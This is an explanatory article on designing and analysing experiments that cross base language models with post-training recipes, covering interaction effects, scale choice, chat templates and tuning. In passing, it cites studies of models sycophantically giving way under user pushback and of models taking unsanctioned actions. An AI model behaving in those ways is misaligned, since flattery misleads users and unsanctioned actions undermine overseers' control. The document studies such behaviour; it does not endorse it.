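# Crossing base models with post-training recipes: how the experiments are designed, run and read

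## Base models, post-training recipes and the crossed experiment

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. In the second phase, post-training, developers train the base model on far less data until it reliably answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A post-training recipe is a fixed combination of data, training objective, algorithm and settings, and in principle anyone can apply the same recipe to any base model.

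A crossed experiment systematically combines several base models with one or more post-training recipes to test whether a recipe's effect depends on the base model.

### How developers make an assistant

Most companies keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data and intermediate models for every stage, so its models show most clearly how much data each stage uses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This was followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents.

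Mid-training is the least settled of these terms. *OctoThinker* (2025) cites hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage that strengthens chosen skills while preserving general competence. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes the lack of a standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. The checkpoint (saved copy) that a developer releases as "base" has often been through mid-training, so for anyone who starts from that checkpoint, mid-training is the last part of pretraining.

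Mid-training matters for crossed experiments because its data can overlap with post-training data. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains example conversations from an earlier Ai2 recipe, Tülu 3, along with written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues compared a mix that included such material with one that didn't, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The base model trained with the material scored higher on every measure. Applying Tülu 3 to Olmo 3's base therefore trains the model again on some of the same examples.

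Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, names three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ai2 applied them one after another to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models to make Tülu 3, which it released in November 2024.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce given example responses. The objective barely differs from pretraining. For a conversation with tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, …, training minimizes

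L = −Σ log p(*t*ⱼ | all earlier tokens),

but the sum runs only over tokens in the assistant's responses, whereas in pretraining it runs over every token. The model sees the user's words and gets no credit for predicting them.

**Preference optimization** trains a model on comparisons between responses. Tülu 3 uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Each training item has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the model's probabilities at the start of this training.

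**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains the model on its own responses to prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Responses that pass the check earn a reward, and training makes them more likely. This stage depends on the starting model because a model that never produces a correct answer never earns a reward.

Ai2 releases a checkpoint after each stage, and its *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists them for Tülu 3 and for OLMo 2, a model family that Ai2 pretrained itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the team used the best practices from Tülu 3 for the chat versions of OLMo 2. This gives two separately pretrained families with closely related post-training, which can be used in a crossed experiment. Newer recipes are harder to move between bases because part of their data comes from the base model itself.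 Lambert describes pipelines with many rounds, in which the current model writes new responses, a judge scores them, and the results are used in the next round.

### Rows, columns and the missing cell

The easiest comparison is between a base model and its own chat version, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ("70B" means 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network). The difference between them is the effect of Meta's recipe on that base, but it doesn't show what the recipe would do to another base. The recipe's data may have taught the new behavior from scratch, in which case it should work on almost any base, or it may have brought out something Llama learned in pretraining, in which case it might fail on OLMo 2. Either explanation would fit the same difference between the two Llama models. Comparing two companies' chat models is even less informative,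 because both the base and the recipe change.

The remedy is a table with a row for each base model and a column for each recipe. Each combination is a cell. Two of the families above already fill most of a small one:

| Base model | No post-training | Tülu 3 recipe | Meta's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | the base itself | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
| OLMo 2 32B | the base itself | OLMo 2 32B Instruct (close relative of Tülu 3) | no such model |

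Comparing models along a row holds pretraining fixed and varies the recipe. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this with released models that share a base, looking at which questions each one gives way on when a user pushes back. A model's own DPO checkpoint predicted most of its final pattern, a sibling from the same base predicted far less, and the base predicted least. Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from post-training. Testing whether the same post-training would produce the same pattern on another base requires more than one row.

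A column holds the recipe fixed and varies the base model, so it can show whether the recipe works across different bases. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports one such column, in which three 7B models from different families were trained on the same 100,000 examples of filling in missing code. One of the three, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had already been through instruction training. Scores rose for nearly every combination of model and benchmark, but StarCoder2's stayed the same on two tests where it was already strong before this training. Because the column covers only one recipe, it can't show whether a base that gains little is hard to improve by any method or is a poor match for this dataset.

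With both directions filled in, a researcher can separate these cases by measuring the base-by-recipe interaction, which is how much a recipe's effect differs from one base to another. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) comes close to this with the small table above. It tests whether language models acting as fact-checkers doubt a claim because of the job of the person making it. After allowing for random drift, this doubt rose by 0.021 between the Llama 3.1 base and Tülu 3 70B, and changed by −0.002 between the same base and Meta's Instruct model. It rose by 0.023 in OLMo 2, which has a different base but the same post-training data as Tülu 3. The study concludes that the effect follows the recipe and not the base, which is the natural reading of those three numbers. The Tülu 3 stage checkpoints also fit this reading, with the rise reaching 0.012 after SFT, 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 at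 the end.

When the researchers presented the job through a different cue, however, the effect appeared in Tülu 3 (0.032) but was practically absent in OLMo 2 (0.001). Either the base matters for that version of the test, or the two recipes are less alike than their shared data suggests. There is no result for the fourth combination, Meta's recipe on OLMo 2.

All of these figures are changes from the base model's score before post-training. Two bases can finish far apart because the recipe improved one more than the other or because one was already ahead, and the final scores alone don't distinguish the two cases. Each row therefore needs a baseline measured on its own base model.

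### An early cross: instruction datasets in 2023

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) ran an early large grid of this sort, before most of the models above existed, to find out which public instruction datasets were any good. They used only SFT, and their recipes were 12 datasets, some written by people and some built from the outputs of OpenAI's models, plus two mixtures. Their eight base models were four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, two of its successor LLaMA-2, and one each of two older open models, OPT and Pythia. They used one chat format throughout and trained every model for two epochs (passes through the data), with a lower learning rate and shorter maximum length for the two largest.

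A full cross would have had 112 trained cells. Wang and colleagues trained 38. Only LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B received all 14 recipes, and only one recipe, the larger mixture of human and GPT-written data, reached all eight bases. (LLaMA models trained on that mixture were the first to carry the name Tülu.)

No single dataset was best for everything. Training on worked-out reasoning raised LLaMA 13B's score on grade-school mathematics from 14.5% to 40.0%, but the resulting model did badly in open-ended conversation. The large mixture of datasets was seldom best on any one test but had the best average. The paper called the quality of the base model "extremely important": with the same mixture, LLaMA models beat OPT and Pythia models of similar size on every test, and LLaMA-2 beat LLaMA.

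That second finding concerns final scores. Wang and colleagues also ran most of the benchmarks on the untrained models, so we can calculate how much the mixture added to each base. Comparing these gains gives a different result. The table shows percentages before and after training, with the gain in brackets.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Grade-school mathematics | Coding | General knowledge |
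|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 3.0 → 13.5 (+10.5) | 0.9 → 8.9 (+8.0) | 25.0 → 32.6 (+7.6) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 3.5 → 16.0 (+12.5) | 13.7 → 20.9 (+7.2) | 25.8 → 34.8 (+9.0) |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 10.0 → 25.0 (+15.0) | 20.5 → 29.1 (+8.6) | 31.5 → 44.8 (+13.3) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 12.0 → 37.0 (+25.0) | 26.8 → 33.9 (+7.1) | 41.8 → 49.2 (+7.4) |

In coding, the finished models range from 8.9% to 33.9%, but almost all of that spread was already present in the base models, because the recipe added seven to nine points to each. In mathematics, the same data helped one of LLaMA and LLaMA-2 much more than the other, as they started two points apart and ended twelve apart. The mathematics test used only 200 questions, so each question is worth half a point and the difference between OPT's gain and Pythia's means little. A gap of ten points or more is harder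 to attribute to chance.

In the two complete rows, LLaMA 7B and 13B, the same dataset sometimes had very different effects. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared online, barely changed the 7B model's mathematics score (10.0 to 9.5) but nearly doubled the 13B model's (14.5 to 27.0). The Self-Instruct dataset raised general knowledge by 4.1 points on the 7B model and lowered it by 11.9 on the 13B. Testing either dataset on only one size would have led to the wrong advice for the other. Wang and colleagues' generalization that smaller models benefit most from instruction training holds well for general knowledge, where the mixture's gain fell from 13.3 points at 7B to 0.5 at 65B, but in mathematics the largest gain among the LLaMA models was at 13B.

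Wang and colleagues point to the number of pretraining tokens as the reason LLaMA-2 did so well, and the ordering in the table is consistent with that. But OPT, Pythia and the LLaMA models were trained by different teams on different data, and any of those differences could explain the ordering. A cross of this kind can show that the base model matters, but not which part of pretraining is responsible.

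### What a difference between bases can mean

If one recipe gives different results on different bases, there are at least three possible explanations of what pretraining contributed, and each requires different evidence.

One base model may score higher than another after the same recipe because the test favours it, and not because it contributed anything the recipe used. Wang and colleagues' results for Pythia contain a likely case. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the untrained model scored 28.1% when prompted to reason first and exactly 0.0% when prompted to answer directly. After training, the scores were 29.2% and 31.7%, so the measured gain was 1.1 points with the first prompt and 31.7 points with the second. Many of these tasks offer a short list of possible answers, so blind guessing would score well above zero, and the 28.1% may be little better than guessing. Lack of ability therefore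 cannot explain the 0.0%, which probably reflects the form of the model's output.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* documents the same problem. Its untrained models often wrote the right code and then kept going, which an exact-match test counts as failure. Cutting their output to the correct number of lines recovered much of the missing score, although the trained models still scored higher. Leaked test questions can create the same false impression. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if mid-training data include the test, even rewards unrelated to correctness can appear to work as well as real ones. To check for these problems, researchers can change the prompt format, the stopping rule or the questions, and see whether the difference between bases remains.

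If it does survive, perhaps **the base had the behavior** already, producing it some of the time or under the right prompt, and the recipe made it the usual response. Sampling many outputs from the base before any post-training should then reveal it. This is the first explanation to suspect for a base like Olmo 3's, whose mid-training mix includes post-training conversations.

The base could also **learn the behavior easily**. In this case the behavior is absent or very rare beforehand, but pretraining has prepared the model so that a little more training produces it, while another base needs much more or never learns it. This can't be detected from a single score before training. LLaMA-2's 25-point gain in mathematics looks like an example, because its starting score was close to LLaMA's. But Wang and colleagues took only one answer per question, the model's most likely continuation. LLaMA-2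 may have had many more correct solutions among its less likely outputs, in which case it already had the behavior before training.

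## Stating the comparison: average effects, interaction and choice of scale

The table of base models and recipes has a standard statistical description, the two-way model. It splits the score of base *i* after recipe *j* into five parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the cells. The main effect of the base, αᵢ, is the average of row *i* minus μ, and the main effect of the recipe, βⱼ, is the average of column *j* minus μ. The interaction γᵢⱼ is what remains of the cell's average after subtracting those three terms. The noise ε is the difference between one run and the average run of the same cell. If one of the columns is "no post-training", a recipe's average effect on the base models is its β minus that column's β.

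If every γ is zero, each recipe adds the same amount to every base, so asking whether a recipe's effect depends on the base means asking whether the γs are zero.

With only one run per cell, we can't separate the interaction γ from the residual error ε. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which compares the influence of the language model with that of the written-out reasoning it receives, fits the statistical model without γ and leaves any interaction in the residual. Its justification is that repeat runs are unnecessary because the outputs are deterministic. But if a rerun changes nothing, the residual consists of the interaction plus any chance effects from the choice of questions.

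Results vary between training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measures how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed. The random seed used in post-training contributed a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.15 from sampling. Estimating ε therefore requires repeating the training, because repeated tests of one trained model measure only the variation from sampling.

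### The interaction as a difference of differences

Take two bases, A and B, with column 0 for the untrained model and column 1 for the recipe. Leaving noise aside, the recipe's effect on A is

*y*_A1 − *y*_A0 = (β₁ − β₀) + (γ_A1 − γ_A0),

because μ and α_A occur in both scores and cancel. The effect on B has the same form. Subtracting it from the effect on A removes the βs too:

(*y*_A1 − *y*_A0) − (*y*_B1 − *y*_B0) = γ_A1 − γ_A0 − γ_B1 + γ_B0.

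This quantity is the interaction contrast. It is zero exactly when the recipe does as much for A as for B.

The following scores are invented.

| Base model | Untrained | After the recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| B | 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 points |

The contrast is 30 − 7.3 = 22.7 points. The recipe's average effect is 18.65 points, which doesn't match its effect on either base. An average can be even more misleading when the effects go in opposite directions. In the 2023 grid of instruction datasets, Self-Instruct improved LLaMA 7B's general knowledge and worsened LLaMA 13B's, for an average loss of 3.9 points. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested 1,536 combinations of models and prompt settings and sensibly held that a main effect can be interpreted directly only when the factor doesn't interact with others.

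Comparing two recipes on two bases gives the same contrast whether the table holds final scores or gains, because each base's starting score is subtracted from both entries in its row and cancels. The main effect of the base, α, does change. With final scores, it measures how good the finished models are, and with gains, it measures how much each base improved.

### Points, odds and errors

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the invented table, the recipe raises A's odds from 1 to 4 and B's from 9 to 36 (97.3% is 36/37, rounded). Both odds quadruple, so both log-odds rise by ln 4 = 1.386 and the contrast is zero on the log-odds scale, while the same scores give an interaction of 22.7 points on the percentage scale.

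Other common measures give yet other answers:

| Measure | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 80% | 97.3% | B |
| Gain in percentage points | 30 | 7.3 | A |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.386 | 1.386 | equal |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 60% | 73% | B |

Someone who reports gains will conclude that the recipe suits A, and someone who reports error reduction will conclude that it suits B.

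*Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies what leads models to take unsanctioned actions, argues for using odds to compare rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a much larger relative change. On the logistic scale, moving from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% are changes of about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds. This scale seems right for rare behaviors but is less convincing for someone choosing a model to answer questions, because thirty more correct answers per hundred are worth the same whatever the starting odds.

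Both positions are defensible because they answer different questions. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) accept interactions as statements about the observed scores, but object to inferring an underlying process from them. The scores can show that the recipe added more correct answers on A, but the claim that A learned more from the recipe also assumes that learning is proportional to percentage points, which nobody has shown.

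### Which interactions survive a change of scale

The point is an old one in psychology. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary memory experiment in which recall drops further in one condition than in another. This does not establish that people forget faster in that condition, because recall only reflects the quality of the stored information, and the curve connecting the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves through the same data. The interaction remained under two of them, disappeared under the third and reversed under the fourth. An interaction is called removable if some order-preserving change of scale can eliminate it.

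No order-preserving rescaling can remove a crossing interaction. Suppose the recipe helps A and harms B. An order-preserving rescaling *f* keeps the higher of two scores higher, so *f*(*y*_A1) − *f*(*y*_A0) is positive and *f*(*y*_B1) − *f*(*y*_B0) is negative. The interaction contrast is the first difference minus the second, so it is positive for every such *f*, although its size depends on the scale.

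The same argument works with the rows and columns exchanged. If base A leads before training and base B leads after it, A's lead changes sign on every scale, even if the recipe helped both. One base overtaking another is therefore strong evidence of an interaction, provided the difference is larger than the noise.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) turns this into a rule of thumb. A two-by-two table has two main effects and an interaction, and the smallest of the three could always be an artifact of the scale. In the invented table, the α, β and γ terms are 14.3, 9.3 and 5.7 points in size, so the rule applies to the interaction, γ.

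They also point out that the choice of scale can hide a real interaction. This may have happened in the 2023 grid, where the large instruction mixture improved coding by about the same number of percentage points for OPT and LLaMA-2, but multiplied OPT's odds by 10.8 and LLaMA-2's by 1.4.

In the same grid, Self-Instruct's effect on general knowledge crosses. ShareGPT's effect on mathematics technically crosses too, but the 7B model's score fell by only one question. Wagenmakers and colleagues class an interaction as borderline when one of the effects is zero, because the claim then depends on showing that an effect is absent, which is hard near a floor or ceiling. Crossings are apparently uncommon. They classed four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable.

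In mathematics, LLaMA-2 improves from 12% to 37%, a larger gain than LLaMA's, from 10% to 25%. This difference in gains doesn't involve a crossing, so in principle a change of scale could remove it. But the scale would be a strange one, because it would have to make the gap between the two starting scores as large as the gap between the two final scores. In log-odds, the gains are 1.46 for LLaMA-2 and 1.10 for LLaMA, so the difference is proportionally smaller but remains.

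This comparison is fairly robust because the two bases started with almost equal scores. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend matching the groups' scores before the treatment. For base models, an experimenter could pick checkpoints with equal starting scores. Any real difference after post-training would then be an interaction on every scale. They also suggest an easier check, repeating the analysis on several plausible scales to see whether the pattern stays.

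Tables with at least three bases and three recipes allow one more test, which Loftus takes from measurement theory. Suppose some scale makes the table additive, with values *p*, *q*, *r* for the bases and *a*, *b*, *c* for the recipes. If *r* + *b* > *q* + *c* and *q* + *a* > *p* + *b*, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling *b* and *q* gives *r* + *a* > *p* + *c*. In one of Loftus's hypothetical tables, the first two comparisons hold (0.70 > 0.65 and 0.45 > 0.35) but the third fails (0.50 < 0.55). No rescaling can therefore make that table additive, even though it contains no crossover.

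### Ceilings and floors

Base B in the invented table had only ten points left to gain, so it could not have matched A's gain of thirty. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) met an extreme form of this problem in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They asked five OpenAI models for code under combinations of output format, persona and urgency, and predicted each combined score by adding the separate effects to the baseline. For o3-mini, the baseline was 59.8% and each factor had an effect of 20 to 30 points, so the additive prediction was at least about 120%, which no model could reach. They rightly left o3-mini out of the interaction analysis.

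But a ceiling can't account for their largest interaction, on GPT-4o-mini. One combination of constraints was predicted to score 85.4% and scored 73.2%. A higher score was possible, since one of those constraints alone, an answer in the JSON data format, had given 79.3%.

Using log-odds stretches the scale near 100%, which reduces ceiling effects but doesn't remove them. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on the same mathematics problems in 15 languages and found that larger models have a smaller gap between languages with much online text and those with little. The estimated interaction was −0.265 in log-odds. However, a quarter of the combinations of model and language scored above 90%, so they repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, and the estimate shrank to −0.188. They conclude that a quarter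 to a third of the original estimate came from the ceiling and that the rest is real.

One possible reason is that the log-odds scale has its limit at 100%, while the highest achievable score on a real test is often lower. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that is always right scores 98%, and B's 97.3% is nearly perfect. Enevoldsen and colleagues also explain that they removed whole models, not just the high-scoring cells, because dropping observations based on their own outcomes biases the estimate.

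Floors cause the opposite problem, because log-odds exaggerate tiny differences near zero. OPT's starting score in coding was 0.9%. If it had been 1.8%, the recipe would have multiplied its odds by 5.3 instead of 10.8. On multiple-choice tests the floor is the guessing rate *c*, and the usual correction replaces a score *p* with (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Correcting for chance can change the size of an interaction. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model's grasp of a fact depends on the form of the question. In the same model, the interaction between fact and question form accounted for 23% of the variance with a correction for chance and 41% without it.

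### Shares of the variance

Those percentages come from adding up squares. In a complete table of *I* bases and *J* recipes, with the runs in each cell averaged, the total variation splits exactly:

Σ(*y*ᵢⱼ − μ)² = *J* Σαᵢ² + *I* Σβⱼ² + Σγᵢⱼ²

*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to models and datasets. Dividing each term on the right by the left-hand side gives the shares due to the base, the recipe and the interaction. If repeated runs are entered separately, noise also gets a share. The exact split requires a full table. If cells are missing, as in the 2023 grid, the effects overlap and the shares can depend on the method of calculation.

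Noise also inflates the other shares, since chance alone makes some rows and columns look better than others. *SafetyRepro* (2026) therefore reports both η², the uncorrected share, which adds up to 100% over all the terms, and ω², which subtracts the contribution expected from noise. ω² is the better guide to whether a particular factor has a measurable effect.

On the percentage-point scale, the base accounts for 63% of the variance in the invented table, the recipe for 27% and the interaction for 10%. In log-odds, the figures are 72%, 28% and zero. If we replace B with another invented base that goes from 60% to 85.7%, also a fourfold rise in the odds, the base's share on the percentage-point scale drops to 7%, the recipe's rises to 92% and the interaction's falls below 1%. A and the recipe are the same as before, so the shares changed only because the two bases are now more alike.

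Zhao and colleagues saw this with real data. They compared pretrained models that make predictions from tables, and most of the variation came from differences between datasets. When they added five older methods to the comparison, the shares of variation due to the model and to the interaction grew on regression tasks. The shares can also change when the rows and columns stay almost the same. Elhelo and colleagues followed one model through training and found that the form of the question accounted for 84% of the variance early in pretraining and 3% in the finished model.

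A claim that "the base explains 63% of the variance" applies only to the particular bases and recipes in the table, on one test and one scale. A researcher can make the choice of base look more important by including a very weak one.

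## Keeping one recipe the same across model families

The two-way model assumes that a recipe is the same treatment for every base model. But many of a recipe's settings refer to things that differ between families, such as the markers that open a turn in a conversation. If the settings suit base A better than base B, B gains less, and the shortfall is counted in the interaction term γ. This is a false interaction for questions about pretraining, because it comes from how well the settings fit each model.

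### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a question to mark who is speaking and where the answer begins. Only some base models have an official one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) omits its template experiments for Llama 3.1 8B because that model has no official template.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of prompt matters by testing two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. The R1 template describes, in ordinary words, an assistant that reasons first and then answers inside tags. The Qwen template uses that family's own chat markers and asks for the final answer in a box. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500, one of the benchmarks, contains 500 competition problems.

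| Prompt | 1.5B, average | 7B, average | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

The same 7B network solves none of MATH-500 or more than two thirds of it, depending on the text around the question.

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model under three of these formats, using a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs finished at about 40%. Because the starting scores differed, the gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with no template. Most of the gain with the R1 template was accuracy that the model had lost when the template was applied.

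In a cross, a shared prompt template affects some base models differently from others. Liu and colleagues asked six base models 500 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek bases answered more often with the R1 template, while the Qwen2.5 bases answered every time without a template. Using the R1 template for every model therefore lowers Qwen's starting score and raises Llama's, which makes reinforcement learning seem to do far more for Qwen.

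The warning sign is a steep gain early in training from a starting score well below what the same model gets with another prompt. The remedy is to score each base model before training under several formats, including the bare question and worked examples, choose the best format on a separate set of questions, and measure the gain from there. Repeating the training with a second template also helps, because the template can change which data looks best. With the R1 template, the 1.5B model plateaued lower when trained on narrow question sets, but with the Qwen template its best result came from training on easy grade-school problems.

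### Starting scores that are too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in 2025 that errors of this kind had already distorted a popular line of research. They compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers with Qwen's official figures and with a standardized re-evaluation. Most of these papers reported large gains from unusual or very weak rewards. In most of the papers the starting scores were well below those references, and in several the trained model scored lower than its own base model did when properly tested. The likely causes were the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures and output limits that were too short.

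They relied on the re-evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which gives MATH-500 baselines of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 51.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 64.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, started Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49%. It reported that rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 16.4 points to about 65%, barely above the corrected baseline. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points to about 78%, which is still clearly above that baseline.

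This subtraction is only suggestive, because the final score comes from one evaluation and the starting score from another. A better evaluation might have raised both. Settling the matter requires running both models through the same test, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs. Their analysis is therefore good evidence that the published gains are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the gains are absent. Hochlehnert and colleagues did test models before and after training in the same set-up, and found that three published reinforcement-learning recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500.

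An evaluation error can distort the interaction contrast only if it lowers one family's scores more than another's, because an equal loss across all bases cancels out. Prompt format is a plausible source of such an error here, since Liu and colleagues' 50.6% with the Qwen template is close to the 49% in *Spurious Rewards*. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes Qwen-Math as highly sensitive to the prompt. It repeats the experiment with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer, the form its checker reads, and matches all other hyperparameters.

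The checker can favour a model family. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) scored the same models on MATH-500 with two checkers, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. Switching from the standard checker to Math-Verify lowered the Kimi-K2 base from 93.8% to 89.0% but raised the Llama 3 70B base from 52.6% to 53.2%. It also shrank the gap between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B from 10.8 points to 0.8. Checking a sample of rejected answers from every cell by hand is an easy way to catch this.

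### Tokenizers, stopping and length limits

Each family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so one dataset becomes a different number of tokens for each base. If a worked solution takes 1,800 tokens with one tokenizer and 2,200 with another, a limit of 2,048 tokens keeps the whole solution for the first base but cuts off the ending for the second, which is then trained on solutions that stop before the answer. Researchers can detect this by counting the truncated examples for each base. They can fix it by raising the limit until nothing is cut, or by removing any example that is too long for one base from the training data for every base.

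A chat marker that is a single familiar token for one model family may split into several tokens for another, or may be a reserved token that the model never saw in pretraining and has to learn from scratch. Software can also insert special tokens twice. The code behind *SafetyRepro* could put two start-of-text tokens before a prompt for Mistral and Yi models. This shifted the probabilities of all candidate answers together, so it did not change the top choice, but it would have made a comparison of raw probabilities wrong. Printing one fully processed example for each base model and reading it token by token reveals most such mistakes. Writing the template in ordinary words avoids the unfamiliar markers.

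A model also needs an end token, which the software uses as the signal to stop generating. Base models usually end a document with one token, while chat data often ends a turn with another. If the software checks for only one of them, a model that has learned the other keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, and the checker may read an answer from the extra text. Training can cause the same failure when the end token is also used as padding, the filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long. This is a common shortcut for bases that have no padding token. If the training code ignores all padding, it ignores the real end tokens too, so the model never learns to stop. In either case, the affected base hits the output limit much more often than the others. The experimenter should keep the real end token in the training loss and have the software stop at either end token.

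Context length, the number of tokens a model can handle at once, sets a harder limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens but gave those built on Qwen2.5-Math only 4,096. A shared limit of 4,096 would cut off the answers of models that reason at length, and the researchers found that such cuts lower scores substantially. If one base has a short context, a fair cross needs tasks and training examples that fit within it.

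*SafetyRepro* measured a case in which a length limit affected model families differently. Its early version cut the end off prompts longer than 2,048 tokens, which removed the test question and the cue to answer. After the researchers corrected this and seven other errors, most of them minor, Yi's scores rose by 3.5 points on average, while Qwen's fell by 0.6 and Mistral's by 1.0. The same faulty code had therefore shifted the differences between Yi and the other two models by more than four points.

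### Instruction-like data already in the base

Other bases besides Olmo 3 have instruction-like data in their pretraining. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied one reinforcement-learning recipe to Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 bases. It reports that the Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions and reflect on their own work because of synthetic data in their pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data includes question-and-answer pairs from chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers trained on each question and answer as one continuous text, which would explain why the bare question works so well as a prompt.

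Such a base starts high with a familiar prompt, which makes the recipe seem to add little, and low with an unfamiliar one, which makes the recipe seem powerful. Pretraining has made a difference in both cases, but it would be wrong to say that the base learns better from reinforcement learning. A high rate of answering with no template is a useful sign of such a base. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate among the bases that Liu and colleagues tested, which they took to mean that it was nearly a pure base model.

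Changing the prompt can't remove data that a model has already been trained on. An experimenter can instead choose bases whose training data is published, or train the other base on the data it lacks. Liu and colleagues tried the second approach with Llama 3.2 3B. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model, but it improved the model much more after extra pretraining on mathematical text, and also after a further round on questions joined with their answers. Since the second dataset was also mathematical, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of more mathematics.

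### One learning rate, or one for each base

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the best value depends on the model. A rate that is too low leaves the base almost unchanged, and one that is too high can destroy abilities it had. Let *G*_A(λ) be the gain of base A at learning rate λ. An experiment with identical settings measures

*G*_A(λ₀) − *G*_B(λ₀)

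at one shared rate λ₀. With separate tuning, the comparison is

max *G*_A(λ) − max *G*_B(λ),

where each maximum is over the rates tried. These invented gains show how far apart the two can be:

| Learning rate | Gain of A | Gain of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 8 | 19 | −11 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| 0.00002 | 14 | 3 | +11 |
| Best for each base | 20 | 19 | +1 |

An experimenter who ran only the middle row would conclude that the recipe suits A, but running only the top row would lead to the opposite conclusion. If a base's gain is still rising at the edge of the range, the experimenter should extend the range for every base.

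Using identical settings shows what happens when a developer applies a finished recipe to another base. Tuning separately shows how much a method can get out of each base, which is closer to measuring what pretraining supplied. A claim about pretraining should come with both results. This usually requires no extra runs, since a sweep over the same learning rates for every base already includes the identical-settings comparison at each rate. An interaction that disappears after tuning came from the settings, while one that persists is more likely to reflect the bases themselves, though templates or data could still be responsible.

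Tuning is fair only if each base gets the same search budget. Suppose all the settings are equally good and chance moves each measured gain by a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of three tries then overstates the true gain by 1.7 points on average, and the best of ten by 3.1. A base given ten tries would therefore appear to gain 1.4 points more, on average, than a base with the same true gain given three. Equal numbers of tries make this bias similar across bases. Retraining at the chosen setting with a new random seed and testing on fresh questions removes the bias.

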